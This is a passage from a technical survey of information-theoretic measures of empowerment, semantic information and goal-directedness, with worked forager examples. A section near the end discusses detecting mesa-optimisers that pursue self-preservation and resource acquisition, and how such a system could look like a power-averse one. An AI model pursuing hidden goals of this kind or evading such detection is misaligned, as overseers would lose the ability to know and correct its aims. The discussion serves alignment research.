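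When chance affects the results, counting them is not enough to measure empowerment. The forager goes left or right and observes whether it finds food. Before it sees the cue, either choice succeeds half the time, so its choice doesn't affect the odds and its empowerment is zero. Once it has seen a cue that points left, going left succeeds 90% of the time and going right 10%, and the capacity of the channel from choice to result is 0.531 bits. The cue gives the animal control over whether it eats, even though its available movements are the same. Klyubin and colleagues note more generally that knowing the state of a channel can raise its capacity.

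### What the control is for

An animal that can reliably make itself hungry is as empowered as one that can reliably feed itself, because the measure does not depend on whether an outcome is good for the animal. Suppose one room has a lever that delivers food and another has four switches, each of which turns a lamp on or off. The lever gives 1 bit of empowerment and the switches give 4. An agent that maximises only its empowerment will choose the room with the switches, at least until hunger starts to limit what it can do.

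Klyubin and colleagues accept this consequence. In a companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), they consider animals that evolve in total darkness under selection for empowerment alone. Such animals would lose their eyes if seeing used resources. But if an animal could produce a flash that its own eyes detected, selection would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful to it.

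If we assume that all actions have the same effect once an agent is dead, its empowerment is then zero. Places near a predator therefore become less attractive to an agent that maximizes empowerment, and it has a reason to stay alive even if nobody programs survival as a separate goal. However, empowerment doesn't give the agent a task to pursue while it is alive. On an unlimited open grid, where every cell has the same empowerment, it has no reason to move.

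The claim in the title of their paper, that an agent should seek empowerment "all else being equal", is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that empowerment can completely replace a utility function. An agent that has a goal but cannot yet tell which action serves it can sensibly prefer the action that leaves more options.

Restricting which outcomes count can make control more useful. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to select the parts of the future state that an agent seeks to control. With a sensor that registers only food, the lever gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment and the lamps give it none. But someone has to choose the sensor, which brings back part of the external goal that empowerment was supposed to replace.

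### Feedback and directed information

Klyubin and colleagues' definition of empowerment assumes that the agent fixes all n actions in advance. This understates the forager's control over whether it finds food on the second morning. The second cue has not arrived yet, so any pair of choices made now gives a 50% chance of finding food, and two-step empowerment is zero. But the animal can wait for the second cue and then either find food or avoid it with 90% reliability.

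Mutual information no longer measures influence once each action can depend on earlier observations. If an animal follows its cue for 1,000 mornings, its record of actions is identical to the record of cues. The two records share 1,000 bits, even though the animal's actions don't affect where the cue points.

The mutual information between a sequence of actions and a sequence of observations can include information that flows from the observations to the actions. It is a sum with one term for each observation, and each term is the amount that the whole sequence of actions reveals about that observation, given the observations before it. The whole sequence includes later actions, which may be responses to the observation.

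James Massey's directed information, which he introduced in 1990, leaves out the later actions:

I(A→O) = Σₜ I(A₁…Aₜ ; Oₜ | O₁…Oₜ₋₁)

Here Oₜ is the observation that follows action Aₜ. Each term measures how much information the actions so far give about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations give. For the animal that follows its cue, the actions so far give no information about where the next cue will point, so the directed information from actions to cues is zero. If the agent never reacts to its observations, its later actions add no information about earlier observations, so directed information equals ordinary mutual information.

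Closed-loop empowerment, a version associated with Philippe Capdepuy, is the largest directed information that any policy can achieve:

closed-loop empowerment = max over policies of I(A→O)

The policy can depend on all earlier actions and observations but not on later ones. The sum includes every observation along the way, whereas Klyubin and colleagues' n-step version includes only the last. Once the forager has seen its first cue, its choice on each of the two mornings provides 0.531 bits of information about whether it finds food, so its closed-loop empowerment is 1.06 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a measure of this kind for people, because they can see what is happening while they act. Swapping the roles of actions and observations gives a measure of how much an agent's observations influence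 its later actions, which later work calls plasticity.

When several agents share an environment, each agent's control depends on the others. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv put two agents in one grid world and found that the agents' empowerment depended on how much they interacted and how much information they shared.

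### Information that a system needs to persist

Another objection to utility functions is that if a scientist assigns a goal to a system and counts the information that serves it, the result is meaningful to the scientist but perhaps not to the system. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) therefore wanted a definition of semantic information that was based on the system's own behaviour and would apply equally to a bacterium, a hurricane and a rock. Their standard was whether the information helps the system continue to exist.

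Their method is a thought experiment that a computer can carry out. It requires dividing the world into a system and its environment, choosing a length of time, and defining a viability function, which measures how well the system has kept itself in existence by the end of that time. One first runs the system and its environment normally and records the viability, then scrambles the information the system has about its environment and runs everything again. Any difference in viability is an effect of the information, because nothing else has changed.

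Some birds store food around a forest and remember where. Scrambling amounts to putting each bird in a random forest. The birds and forests are as healthy as before, but the memories no longer match the places, so more birds die within the year. Moving rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many remain intact a year later, so their information about their surroundings has little value. Unlike rocks, hurricanes depend on a constant supply of energy, which they get from warm water. But a hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean under a cool atmosphere does about as well as before, so its information about its surroundings also has little value.

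Complete scrambling shows whether information matters but not how much of it does. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore define partial scrambling by a function φ that groups the states of the environment. The system keeps its information about which group the environment is in and loses all information about differences within the group. Each grouping preserves some number of bits and results in some viability. The highest viability for each number of bits forms the information/viability curve. The amount of semantic information is the smallest number of bits at which viability is the same as without scrambling:

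semantic information = min over φ of I(X ; φ(Y)), subject to unchanged viability

where X is the state of the system and Y that of the environment.

Their worked example is a simulated agent in the middle of a row of five locations. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent knows which, so it has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. It can eat anything within one location of itself, and it dies if it does not eat soon enough. If the food is in one of the three middle locations, the agent can eat at once without knowing which. Merging these three therefore does not affect its survival. Distinguishing far left, the middle group and far right takes 1.37 bits, so 59% of the agent's information is semantic.

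### The forager with an irrelevant sensor

The same procedure works on the forager, with a few simplifications. Suppose that it dies after three mornings in a row without food, and that the viability function is its expected lifetime. Suppose also that it has a second sensor, which registers whether it is raining on the far side of a hill. Rain there has a probability of one half and is unrelated to food. Together, the two sensors give the animal 1.531 bits of information about its environment each morning. The table gives the effect of scrambling one or both signals every morning for the rest of its life.

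| Signal scrambled | Bits left each morning | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.531 | 1,110 mornings |
| Rain | 0.531 | 1,110 mornings |
| Food cue | 1 | 14 mornings |
| Both | 0 | 14 mornings |

Only the 0.531 bits from the food cue are semantic. Scrambling the rain signal removes almost twice as much information but does not affect survival. The agent needs all of the food cue's information to live as long as it does, because adding enough noise to lower the cue's accuracy from 90% to 80% reduces the information to 0.278 bits and the expected lifetime to 155 mornings.

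Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define the meaning, or semantic content, of a system's state as the probability of each state of the environment given that state, after scrambling has removed every meaningless bit. Suppose the cue points left and the second sensor registers rain. The semantic content is then a 90% chance that the food is on the left and a 10% chance that it is on the right, with rain and dry weather equally likely in both cases. The rain is not part of the meaning because the scrambling removed the sensor's correlation with the weather.

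If the forager goes against its cue, its expected lifetime is 3.7 mornings, and scrambling the cue raises this to 14. The same 0.531 bits are still semantic, because they affect survival, but their value is now negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert can therefore distinguish the animals that score the same on Shannon's measure. Their account also allows a system to be mistaken about the world, which philosophers often require of a theory of meaning.

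### What counts as viability

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's own viability function is the negative of the Shannon entropy of the system's state. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of an organism's matter are alive. By one estimate, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2^46,000,000. A system whose state has high entropy is therefore almost certainly not alive.

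The choice also makes it possible to compare, in physical units, the benefit of information with the work needed to acquire it. By Landauer's principle, acquiring a bit generally takes at least k_B T ln 2 of work, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places and the system has time to visit only one, the bit that identifies the right place provides an extra half a million joules on average. For the agent with five locations, 2.32 bits of information prevent 22.1 bits of entropy, a ratio of about 9.5. These comparisons assume the minimum work, and a real organism may use far more energy to acquire the same information.

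Low entropy is necessary for staying alive but doesn't guarantee it. If the only states were "alive" and "dead", an animal that was certainly dead would have zero entropy and therefore the highest possible viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid this by adding the uncertainty about how matter is arranged within each state, which is large for a decayed body. They also concede that their function does not measure whether an organism keeps its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. When "alive" can be defined, the probability of being alive or the expected lifetime is a more natural measure for most purposes.

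### A simulated forager with a noisy sensor

Kolchinsky and Wolpert distinguish information that a system has at the start from information that it acquires later. They measure the second kind by transfer entropy, the amount of information that the environment's current state provides about the system's next state beyond what the system's current state provides. Transfer entropy resembles directed information from environment to system, but uses only the latest state instead of the whole history.

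Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, tested this version on a forager that moves over a square plain 100 units wide. The plain has about 1,000 pieces of food on it at any time, each worth a tenth of a tank of fuel. The forager starts with half a tank and burns fuel as it travels in a straight line at constant speed. When it detects food within four units, it turns towards it and keeps going until it has collected something. It collects whatever comes within one unit. Its viability is its expected lifetime.

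Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information by adding an error to the direction it turned. At a noise level of η, the error is equally likely to be anything up to η × 180 degrees on either side, and the forager gains log₂(1/η) bits of information from each detection. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

Expected lifetime hardly changed until the noise reached a threshold, then fell steeply. The threshold follows from geometry. A forager that collects food within a distance r and detects it within a distance R is certain to reach a target at distance R only if its error is no larger than the angle whose sine is r/R. When R is four times r, this angle is 14.5 degrees, which corresponds to 3.64 bits per detection. When the noise was below the threshold, runs lasted about 15 times as long as a full tank of fuel. According to a formula that agreed with the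 simulations, a forager with a completely random sensor lasts less than one tank.

The threshold was the same at six speeds and with four search strategies, including random walks and Lévy walks, which mix short and long moves. It was also the same whether viability was measured as the average or the median lifetime. This is good evidence that the threshold depends on the forager's sensor and reach rather than on one particular setting of the model.

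Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition is stricter than this threshold because it requires viability to be exactly unchanged. Even a small error makes the forager travel slightly further, so every extra bit lengthens its life a little. At six bits, a target at the edge of its range is effectively about 0.1% further away than with a perfect sensor, and each further bit cuts this excess by about three quarters. A perfect sensor gives an unlimited number of bits per detection, so the strict definition would make the forager's semantic information infinite. The figure of 3.64 bits depends on ignoring small losses, and the definition does not specify how small. Sophistication likewise leaves the size of its slack unspecified.

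The figure could also be too high. The simulations apply the same noise for near and distant food, but food two units away allows an error of 30 degrees, and specifying a direction that precisely takes only 2.58 bits. A scrambling method that took distance into account could preserve the forager's lifetime with less information on average. Sowinski and colleagues tested one family of scramblings, but the definition requires the best possible one, which may be impractical to find for a system with many parts.

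### Persistence as a goal

Sowinski and colleagues call viability endogenous, meaning that it comes from the system itself, and contrast it with a utility function that someone imposes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert more cautiously say that the scientist analysing the system chooses the viability function, the boundary between system and environment, and the length of time to consider. They defend using viability because, unlike utility, it makes sense for any physical system, and because an agent almost always has to keep existing to achieve anything else over a long period.

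This is a reasonable defence of survival as a minimum, but it leaves out information an agent needs for its other goals. A well-fed animal may need a scent to find a mate. If scrambling the scent doesn't affect how long the animal lives, all the information in it is meaningless by this definition.

Polani and colleagues' colony is a clearer example because its goals of surviving and reproducing conflict. Suppose that cells not staked on growth never die. A colony that only has to survive can then stake nothing at any size and live for ever, without any information about its own size. To have the best chance of reproducing, the same colony in the same surroundings needs 3.70 bits of that information, and it dies without reproducing about 60% of the time, averaged over starting sizes.

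If the system studied is the colony's whole line of descent, which does persist by reproducing, then the gamble contributes to viability, and so does the information behind it. But this choice of system makes persistence coincide with the goal the scientist already had in mind. The system's boundary then serves as a utility function chosen by someone outside the system.

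## Inferring goals from behaviour by compression (2008–2026)

An observer can try to infer a system's goal from its behaviour instead of choosing one for it. But every behaviour maximises some utility function. A stone lying on a hillside perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 for lying still and 0 for anything else, but we learn nothing about the stone from this. A goal is informative only if it makes behaviour easier to predict or shorter to describe, and several researchers have tried to measure by how much.

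### Optimisation power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), began with the size of the target that a system hits. The observer ranks all possible outcomes by the system's preferences and finds what share of them are at least as good as the outcome it reached:

optimisation power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Reaching the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes scores 10 bits, the second best scores 9, and an outcome halfway down the ranking scores 1.

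If the outcomes are not equally likely, the observer weights them by a baseline, meaning their probabilities if the system had made no effort or had taken some default action. The score then depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose the forager finds food on ten mornings in a row:

| Baseline | Probability of food on all ten mornings | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| An animal that guesses | 0.001 | 10 bits |
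| An animal with a cue that is right 80% of the time | 0.107 | 3.2 bits |
| An animal with a cue that is right 90% of the time | 0.349 | 1.5 bits |
| An animal that always knows where the food is | 1 | 0 bits |

Yudkowsky used a similar point to explain why people are often unimpressed by AI. They compare a program with what any person would find obvious rather than with random behaviour. The post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares several such measures. In the discussion of the post, one reader argued that finding the right baseline is practically the whole problem. Finding it requires knowing how hard the task was, which is close to what the measure was meant to determine.

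A high score is also weaker evidence of a goal than it seems. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared the score to a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance were at work. Suppose any real optimiser in some setting would score at least 100 bits. A score of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimiser, even though a score that high would occur by chance only once in 1,024 attempts. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the actual outcome is with an optimiser compared with how probable it is without one.

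The score uses only the order of the outcomes. If three outcomes are equally likely, reaching the second best scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or almost as bad as the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to account for how much the outcomes differ in utility by measuring each utility from that of the worst outcome. Adding a terrible outcome with zero probability then changes the result, and the post ends without a satisfactory measure.

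### Utility as description length

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, found a way to express utility itself in bits. Let u(x) be the utility of outcome x, and define a probability model Q in which each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability:

Q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(x)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best code for this model gives each outcome a code word as long as its surprisal:

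log₂ 1/Q(x) = log₂ Z − u(x)

Let P be the distribution of outcomes that the agent's policy actually produces. Averaging over P gives

expected description length = log₂ Z − expected utility

Since Z does not depend on the policy, each one-unit increase in expected utility shortens the expected description by one bit. Maximising expected utility is therefore the same as minimising the expected length of a description of the world in a code designed for the outcomes the agent prefers.

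If the forager's utility is 1 with food and 0 without, then Z is 3 and the model gives food a probability of 2/3. The code uses 0.585 bits for a morning with food and 1.585 bits for a morning without. The code length averages 0.685 bits a morning when the forager follows the cue and 1.085 bits when it guesses. The difference of 0.4 bits equals the 0.4 extra meals a morning that the forager gets by following the cue.

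Wentworth also split the expected description length into two parts:

expected description length = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the actual outcomes, and D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits needed to encode those outcomes with a code designed for Q. When the agent cannot change the entropy, maximising utility means making the world resemble the model as closely as possible. Wentworth showed how to add variables to any problem so that the entropy stays fixed. Without this step, the interpretation can mislead. The guessing forager finds food 50% of the time, and an animal that follows its cue finds it 90% of the time. The guesser is closer to the model's two thirds, with a divergence of 0.085 bits compared with 0.216 for the follower. But the follower's outcomes have much lower entropy (0.469 bits instead of 1), so the sum of its entropy and divergence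 is lower.

In a comment on the post, Matt MacDermott pointed out that active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of perception and action, already represents preferences as a probability distribution and includes the same average among the quantities an agent minimises.

### Why the equivalence does not detect goals

Wentworth's derivation works for every utility function over a finite set of outcomes, including those of the stone that prefers to lie still and a forager that prefers to go hungry. It therefore cannot be used to favour one goal over another or to distinguish systems with goals from systems without them. Another commenter complained that the equivalence is true only in a "degenerate sense". If the state of the world takes 100 bits to specify and an agent dislikes a random quarter of the states, specifying one of the states it likes still takes 99.58 bits, so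 satisfying the agent completely saves only 0.42 bits. Wentworth replied that this is the right answer, because an agent that is happy with three quarters of all states is easy to satisfy.

In the commenter's next example, which is harder to answer, one person wants ten heavy rocks in the bottom row of a wall with 100 holes, and another wants them in the top row. Each goal selects one of about 17 trillion arrangements, a reduction of 44 bits, but filling the top row takes much more lifting. Wentworth replied that energy has other uses, so the description should include the rest of the world, where the agent could have spent it. That seems right for an ideal calculation, but it means that nobody can tell how difficult a task is from the target alone.

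A simpler objection, made in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, is that the number of bits saved depends on the unit of utility, because Wentworth's construction only negates utility and adds a constant. If a meal counts as 10 units instead of 1, following the cue saves 4 bits a morning instead of 0.4, although the animal's behaviour and preferences are the same. I(X;Y) and K(x) have no such arbitrary scale. Wentworth's result usefully translates between utilities and probabilities, but a test for goals needs a competing description of the behaviour.

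Yudkowsky's essay contains a test for attributing a goal to a mind. If an observer sends a message that states what the mind wants and how powerful it is, the receiver should be able to compress the record of later events by more than the message's length. There must also be no better description that leaves out the goal. For example, "the coin always comes up heads" predicts as well as "the coin wants to come up heads" and assumes less.

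Suppose the forager's food lies in a maze whose walls change every night, and each route has ten junctions where the animal turns left or right. An observer who knows the map but not the goal needs 10 bits to record each morning's route. If the animal always takes the shortest route to the food, an observer who knows this needs no bits to record it. Stating the goal and a method for finding shortest routes might take 500 bits, but this makes the whole record shorter after 50 mornings. If the walls never moved, a list of ten turns would describe every morning's route in 10 bits, and stating the goal would only make the description longer.

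### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls it the intentional stance when someone predicts a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He contrasts this with the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics and the system's construction. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the contrast into a calculation. A device in their sense is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent is a goal combined with a tendency to choose the best action for it. The observer averages the probability of the system's actions over all the devices considered, which gives M_device, and over all the agents considered, which gives M_agent. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

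P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

A thermostat is a borderline case because describing it as a device ("heat when it is too cold") and describing it by its goal ("keep the room near the set temperature") are about equally short. The Go-playing program AlphaGo uses a neural network to propose moves, and this network reacts to each position without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device takes a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

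Orseau and colleagues tested the calculation on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon was a possible goal. The possible devices based each move on the previous move and the contents of the cell ahead. Both the goal and device descriptions allowed for some errors. The table gives the surprisal of each path under each description in nats, which are units based on the natural logarithm. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

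| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the odds are about 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. For the circles, they are more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device. The result for the changed goal depends on allowing agents to switch goals occasionally. Otherwise, the agent description takes 92.1 nats and the odds favour a device. For the random path, the calculation gives a 92% probability of a device, although neither description predicts the path better than chance. The calculation only compares the two kinds of description, so it cannot reject both.

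These results depend largely on the observer's lists. Running in circles would look like an agent's behaviour if "keep circling" were on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues accept that their definition is relative to an observer. They also describe a universal version that includes every computable device and every computable utility function, weighted by Solomonoff's universal prior.

In the universal version, the comparison depends heavily on what the observer counts against each description. A program that contains a goal and a general planning method is itself a device, so the device description never needs to be longer than the agent description by more than the length of the planning method. The agent description can be shorter only because the observer does not count that method in its length. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well, which would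 increase the penalty on a device containing a slow planner. Agents' planning would still go unpenalised, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of the goal.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, extend the approach to environments more complex than small grids and use a policy's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

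### Subtracting the complexity of the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed a measure of goal-directed intelligence that also charges for the goal. For an agent in a known environment, a simplified form is

g(π) = max over U of [ min { K(π′) : π′ does at least as well as π at U } − K(U) ]

For each utility function U, the observer finds the simplest policy that achieves at least as much as the agent does, and subtracts the complexity of U from the complexity of that policy. An agent scores highly if, for some simple goal, only complex policies can match its performance. Kosoy's full version also subtracts the complexity of the agent's beliefs about its environment.

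The subtraction gives a low score to goals that merely restate behaviour. The utility function "do exactly what this policy does" is about as complex as the policy, so the result is close to zero. The forager also gets a low score, because "follow the cue" is no more complex than "find food". Unlike the Legg–Hutter score, Kosoy's measure does not need a reward from outside the agent.

Unlimited computing time is a problem here too. In a simple, fully known environment, a program can try every plan and choose the best. The program needs only the goal, a description of the environment and a short search routine, so no agent can have a large margin over it. A chess master would score little more than the forager, because a program that searches all possible games is short, even though nobody could run it. Limiting the running time of the competing policies removes this shortcut but makes the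 score depend on the limit.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal with pure chance instead of with a list of devices. For a given utility function, they consider every level of expected utility that a policy could reach and, at each level, take the most random policy that reaches it. These policies predict what a system pursuing the goal would do at different levels of competence, without assuming anything else about it. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the predictive advantage of the best of them over a uniform guess:

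MEG(π) = max over m of E[ log m(action | situation) − log 1/k ]

Here m is one of the maximum entropy policies and k is the number of possible actions. The formula is for one decision, and the value for a longer task is the sum of the terms for all its decisions.

For a single decision, m gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is zero for random choice and grows with competence. This is Wentworth's model with an adjustable exponent. Multiplying all utilities by ten divides the best β by ten and leaves MEG unchanged, so MEG avoids the problem with units.

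In one example, a mouse sees that cheese is on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, and MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, which is the maximum for one choice between two actions.

The forager that always follows its cue also scores 1 bit a morning, even though it finds food on only 90% of mornings, because the formula evaluates its choice based on what the forager perceives. An animal that always goes left scores zero with respect to food. One that always goes against its cue scores 1 bit, because a negative β predicts its choices perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since avoiding food so reliably is no more likely to be an accident than finding it. They add that anyone who disagrees can give a negative sign to the scores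 of policies that do worse than chance.

If the goal is unknown, the observer chooses some variables and searches for the utility function of those variables that gives the highest MEG. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so calculating a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal very little. The observer has to leave out the actions and look at their effects. If the observer omits the effect the system is aiming at, the score may be misleadingly low, so a low MEG is not evidence that the system has no goal.

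One theorem reduces the number of variables to check. If a system's actions can affect a distant variable only through an intermediate one, the system has at least as much MEG with respect to the intermediate variable as with respect to the distant one. An agent that aims at next week's state of the world therefore also seems to aim at tomorrow's, as long as it can influence next week's state only through tomorrow's.

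### Measurements beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. On three moves in ten, wind pushes it one square further up than intended. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated MEG for the best policy in each case, once for the reward used in the task and once for the best utility function that a neural network could find:

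| Squares in the goal | MEG for the task's reward | MEG for the utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They say the middle column falls because the task gets easier. More policies succeed when the goal is larger, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. However, the score rises again at four squares. The right-hand column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, as if only those were valuable. The best-scoring utility function therefore values fewer squares than the reward that produced the behaviour.

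With one square, the search also found a utility function that scored lower than the known reward. This can happen because the search improves the network step by step and may stop before reaching the best answer, so its result is only a lower bound.

In another experiment, the agent replaced some of its best moves with random ones. When it replaced one move in ten, MEG was 2.4 for the task's reward and 26.1 for the utility function found. When it replaced one in two, MEG was 0.2 and 2.9. The 2.4 is low for an agent that chooses well nine times in ten, probably because of the kind of errors it makes. The maximum entropy policies make serious errors less often than minor ones, but random moves are as likely beside a cliff as anywhere else. The measured strength of a goal therefore depends on what the observer assumes about mistakes.

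MEG also depends on which states the agent visits. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different parts of the grid. Calculating MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible elsewhere.

### Goals and errors cannot be separated by simplicity alone

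Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a person's or system's reward function from its behaviour, so that a machine can pursue the same reward. It usually assumes that people choose well apart from random mistakes, but their mistakes are often systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer could drop this assumption and instead prefer the shortest explanation of the behaviour.

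An agent can be described by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the policy p(R). Without further assumptions, any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

Suppose the forager follows its cue on calm mornings but always goes right when it is windy. Each row of the table explains this behaviour completely:

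| What the animal wants | How it chooses | How to help it |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Well, except that wind confuses it | Shelter it from the wind |
| Food on calm mornings, the right-hand side on windy ones | Always well | Leave it alone |
| Hunger | It picks the side that is worse for its goal, except that wind confuses it | Keep food away from it |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule | No help is possible |

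An animal that wants food and always chooses the best way to get it behaves exactly like one that wants to go hungry and always chooses the worst way to do so. The second animal's description is hardly longer, since it only reverses the goal and the method of choice. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any plausible explanation of human behaviour can be reversed in the same way, so Kolmogorov complexity cannot distinguish a person's values from their opposites.

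They also argue that the shortest explanations are useless. Any planner and reward function that explain a policy π can be run to produce it, so no explanation can be shorter than K(π) by more than a constant. The fixed rule with no wants comes within a constant of this limit. So does a planner that maximises immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, and so does a planner that minimises immediate reward, paired with a reward of −1 for the same actions. An explanation that separates a person's values from their biases contains information that the policy alone does not, so it is probably longer.

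This last step is less rigorous than the others because it depends on the choice of programming language. But the argument from opposite goals does not rely on this step. As long as reversing a goal and a planner takes only a few bits, simplicity can favour one sign over the other only slightly.

Watching an agent in many environments can resolve the ordinary ambiguity about what a rational agent wants, but the animal that wants hunger and always chooses badly behaves the same in every environment as one that wants to avoid hunger and always chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

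Some critics reply that the same argument would undermine physicists' division of their explanations into laws and initial conditions, since a single program that generates all the observations without that division might be just as short. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that compression can identify an agent's goals. Physicists can use either form because both give the same predictions. A helper has to act on a particular division, and the rows of the table call for different actions.

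### Assumptions about rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add normative assumptions, their term for claims about the reward or the planner that observation cannot supply. The usual one is noisy rationality, the assumption that an agent is more likely to choose better options. It rules out the explanation that the forager wants to be hungry, because the animal finds food more often than chance. But because a consistent error looks like a preference, it also favours the explanation that the animal likes the right-hand side on windy mornings.

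To conclude that the wind confuses the animal, the observer has to include this kind of confusion among the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that similarly infers people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. This works if the list of biases is right, but the behaviour doesn't guarantee that it is. Other people may be a better source of assumptions. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share the assumptions an observer would need.

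Orseau's agents and MacDermott's maximum entropy policies also depend on assumptions of this kind. Both can be used to show that a goal predicts behaviour well, but this requires assuming in advance how an agent with that goal would fail.

The assumptions needed also depend on what the observer wants to know. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance, which people take to predict behaviour, from a "preference stance", which they take to find out what someone wants so they can satisfy it. All four explanations of the forager predict its behaviour equally well, so an observer who only wants to predict it need not choose among them.

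### Evidence from inside the agent

Different internal processes can produce the same policy, so looking inside the agent could rule out some explanations. If nothing inside the forager responded differently to places with more food, the fixed rule would become more plausible. If the forager compared the two sides before every choice and the wind disrupted the comparison, confusion would become more plausible than a preference for the right-hand side.

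Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, asked Armstrong on the Alignment Forum whether a perfect model of the human brain would solve the problem. He expected that it would not, unless there was also a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from the model. To see why such a rule is necessary, suppose the forager has an internal signal that rises with the expected amount of food, and it goes to the side with the higher signal. An observer can call the signal "value" and say the animal maximises it, or call it "harm" and say the animal chooses badly. Internal evidence rules out some explanations, but the observer still needs a convention that connects the signal with wanting.

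MacDermott and colleagues nevertheless think that evidence from inside a system could identify which variables it is aiming at, and could be more reliable than its behaviour when circumstances change. They propose applying MEG to utility functions that take a neural network's hidden states as input. They did not test this, and in 2024 they considered methods for reading the algorithms inside networks too immature for this use.

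### Distance from an ideal agent

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, measures agency by the distance between a system's reward function and that of an ideal agent, where a small distance indicates a high degree of agency. The ideal agent's reward combines empowerment with curiosity, which Kapelko defines using prediction errors. Before measuring the distance, Kapelko converts both rewards to a standard form, so that rewards count as the same if they differ only in scale or in ways that don't affect the best policy.

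Kapelko proposes the measure for detecting mesa-optimisers, which are systems produced by training that pursue goals of their own. The evidence is a list of six aims that would help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources and preserving oneself, each matched with curiosity, empowerment or both. Kapelko reports no experiments and does not specify the weights of the two components. Kapelko also calculates that functions close to the ideal one make up a vanishingly small fraction of all possible reward functions. But the calculation gives the same fraction for functions close to any function chosen in advance, so it has no particular bearing on agency.

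The larger difficulty is that the comparison needs the system's reward function. For a trained system whose goal is in doubt, the observer would have to infer the reward from its behaviour. But a mesa-optimiser that seeks power competently could behave exactly like one that aims to avoid power but chooses badly, even though the two would have opposite reward functions and different distances from Kapelko's ideal.

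## Information flowing both ways between agent and environment (2025–2026)

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 measure only how an agent and its environment affect each other, without reference to goals. The most general, by Abel and colleagues, measures the influence of observations on actions in the same way that empowerment measures the influence of actions on observations.

### Influence between any two stretches of time

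Massey's directed information requires two sequences of equal length that both start at the beginning. It can measure how much an animal's observations over its whole life affect its actions, but not how much its observations in one week affect its actions in a later month. This limits its use for studying learning, because experience often affects behaviour long afterwards.

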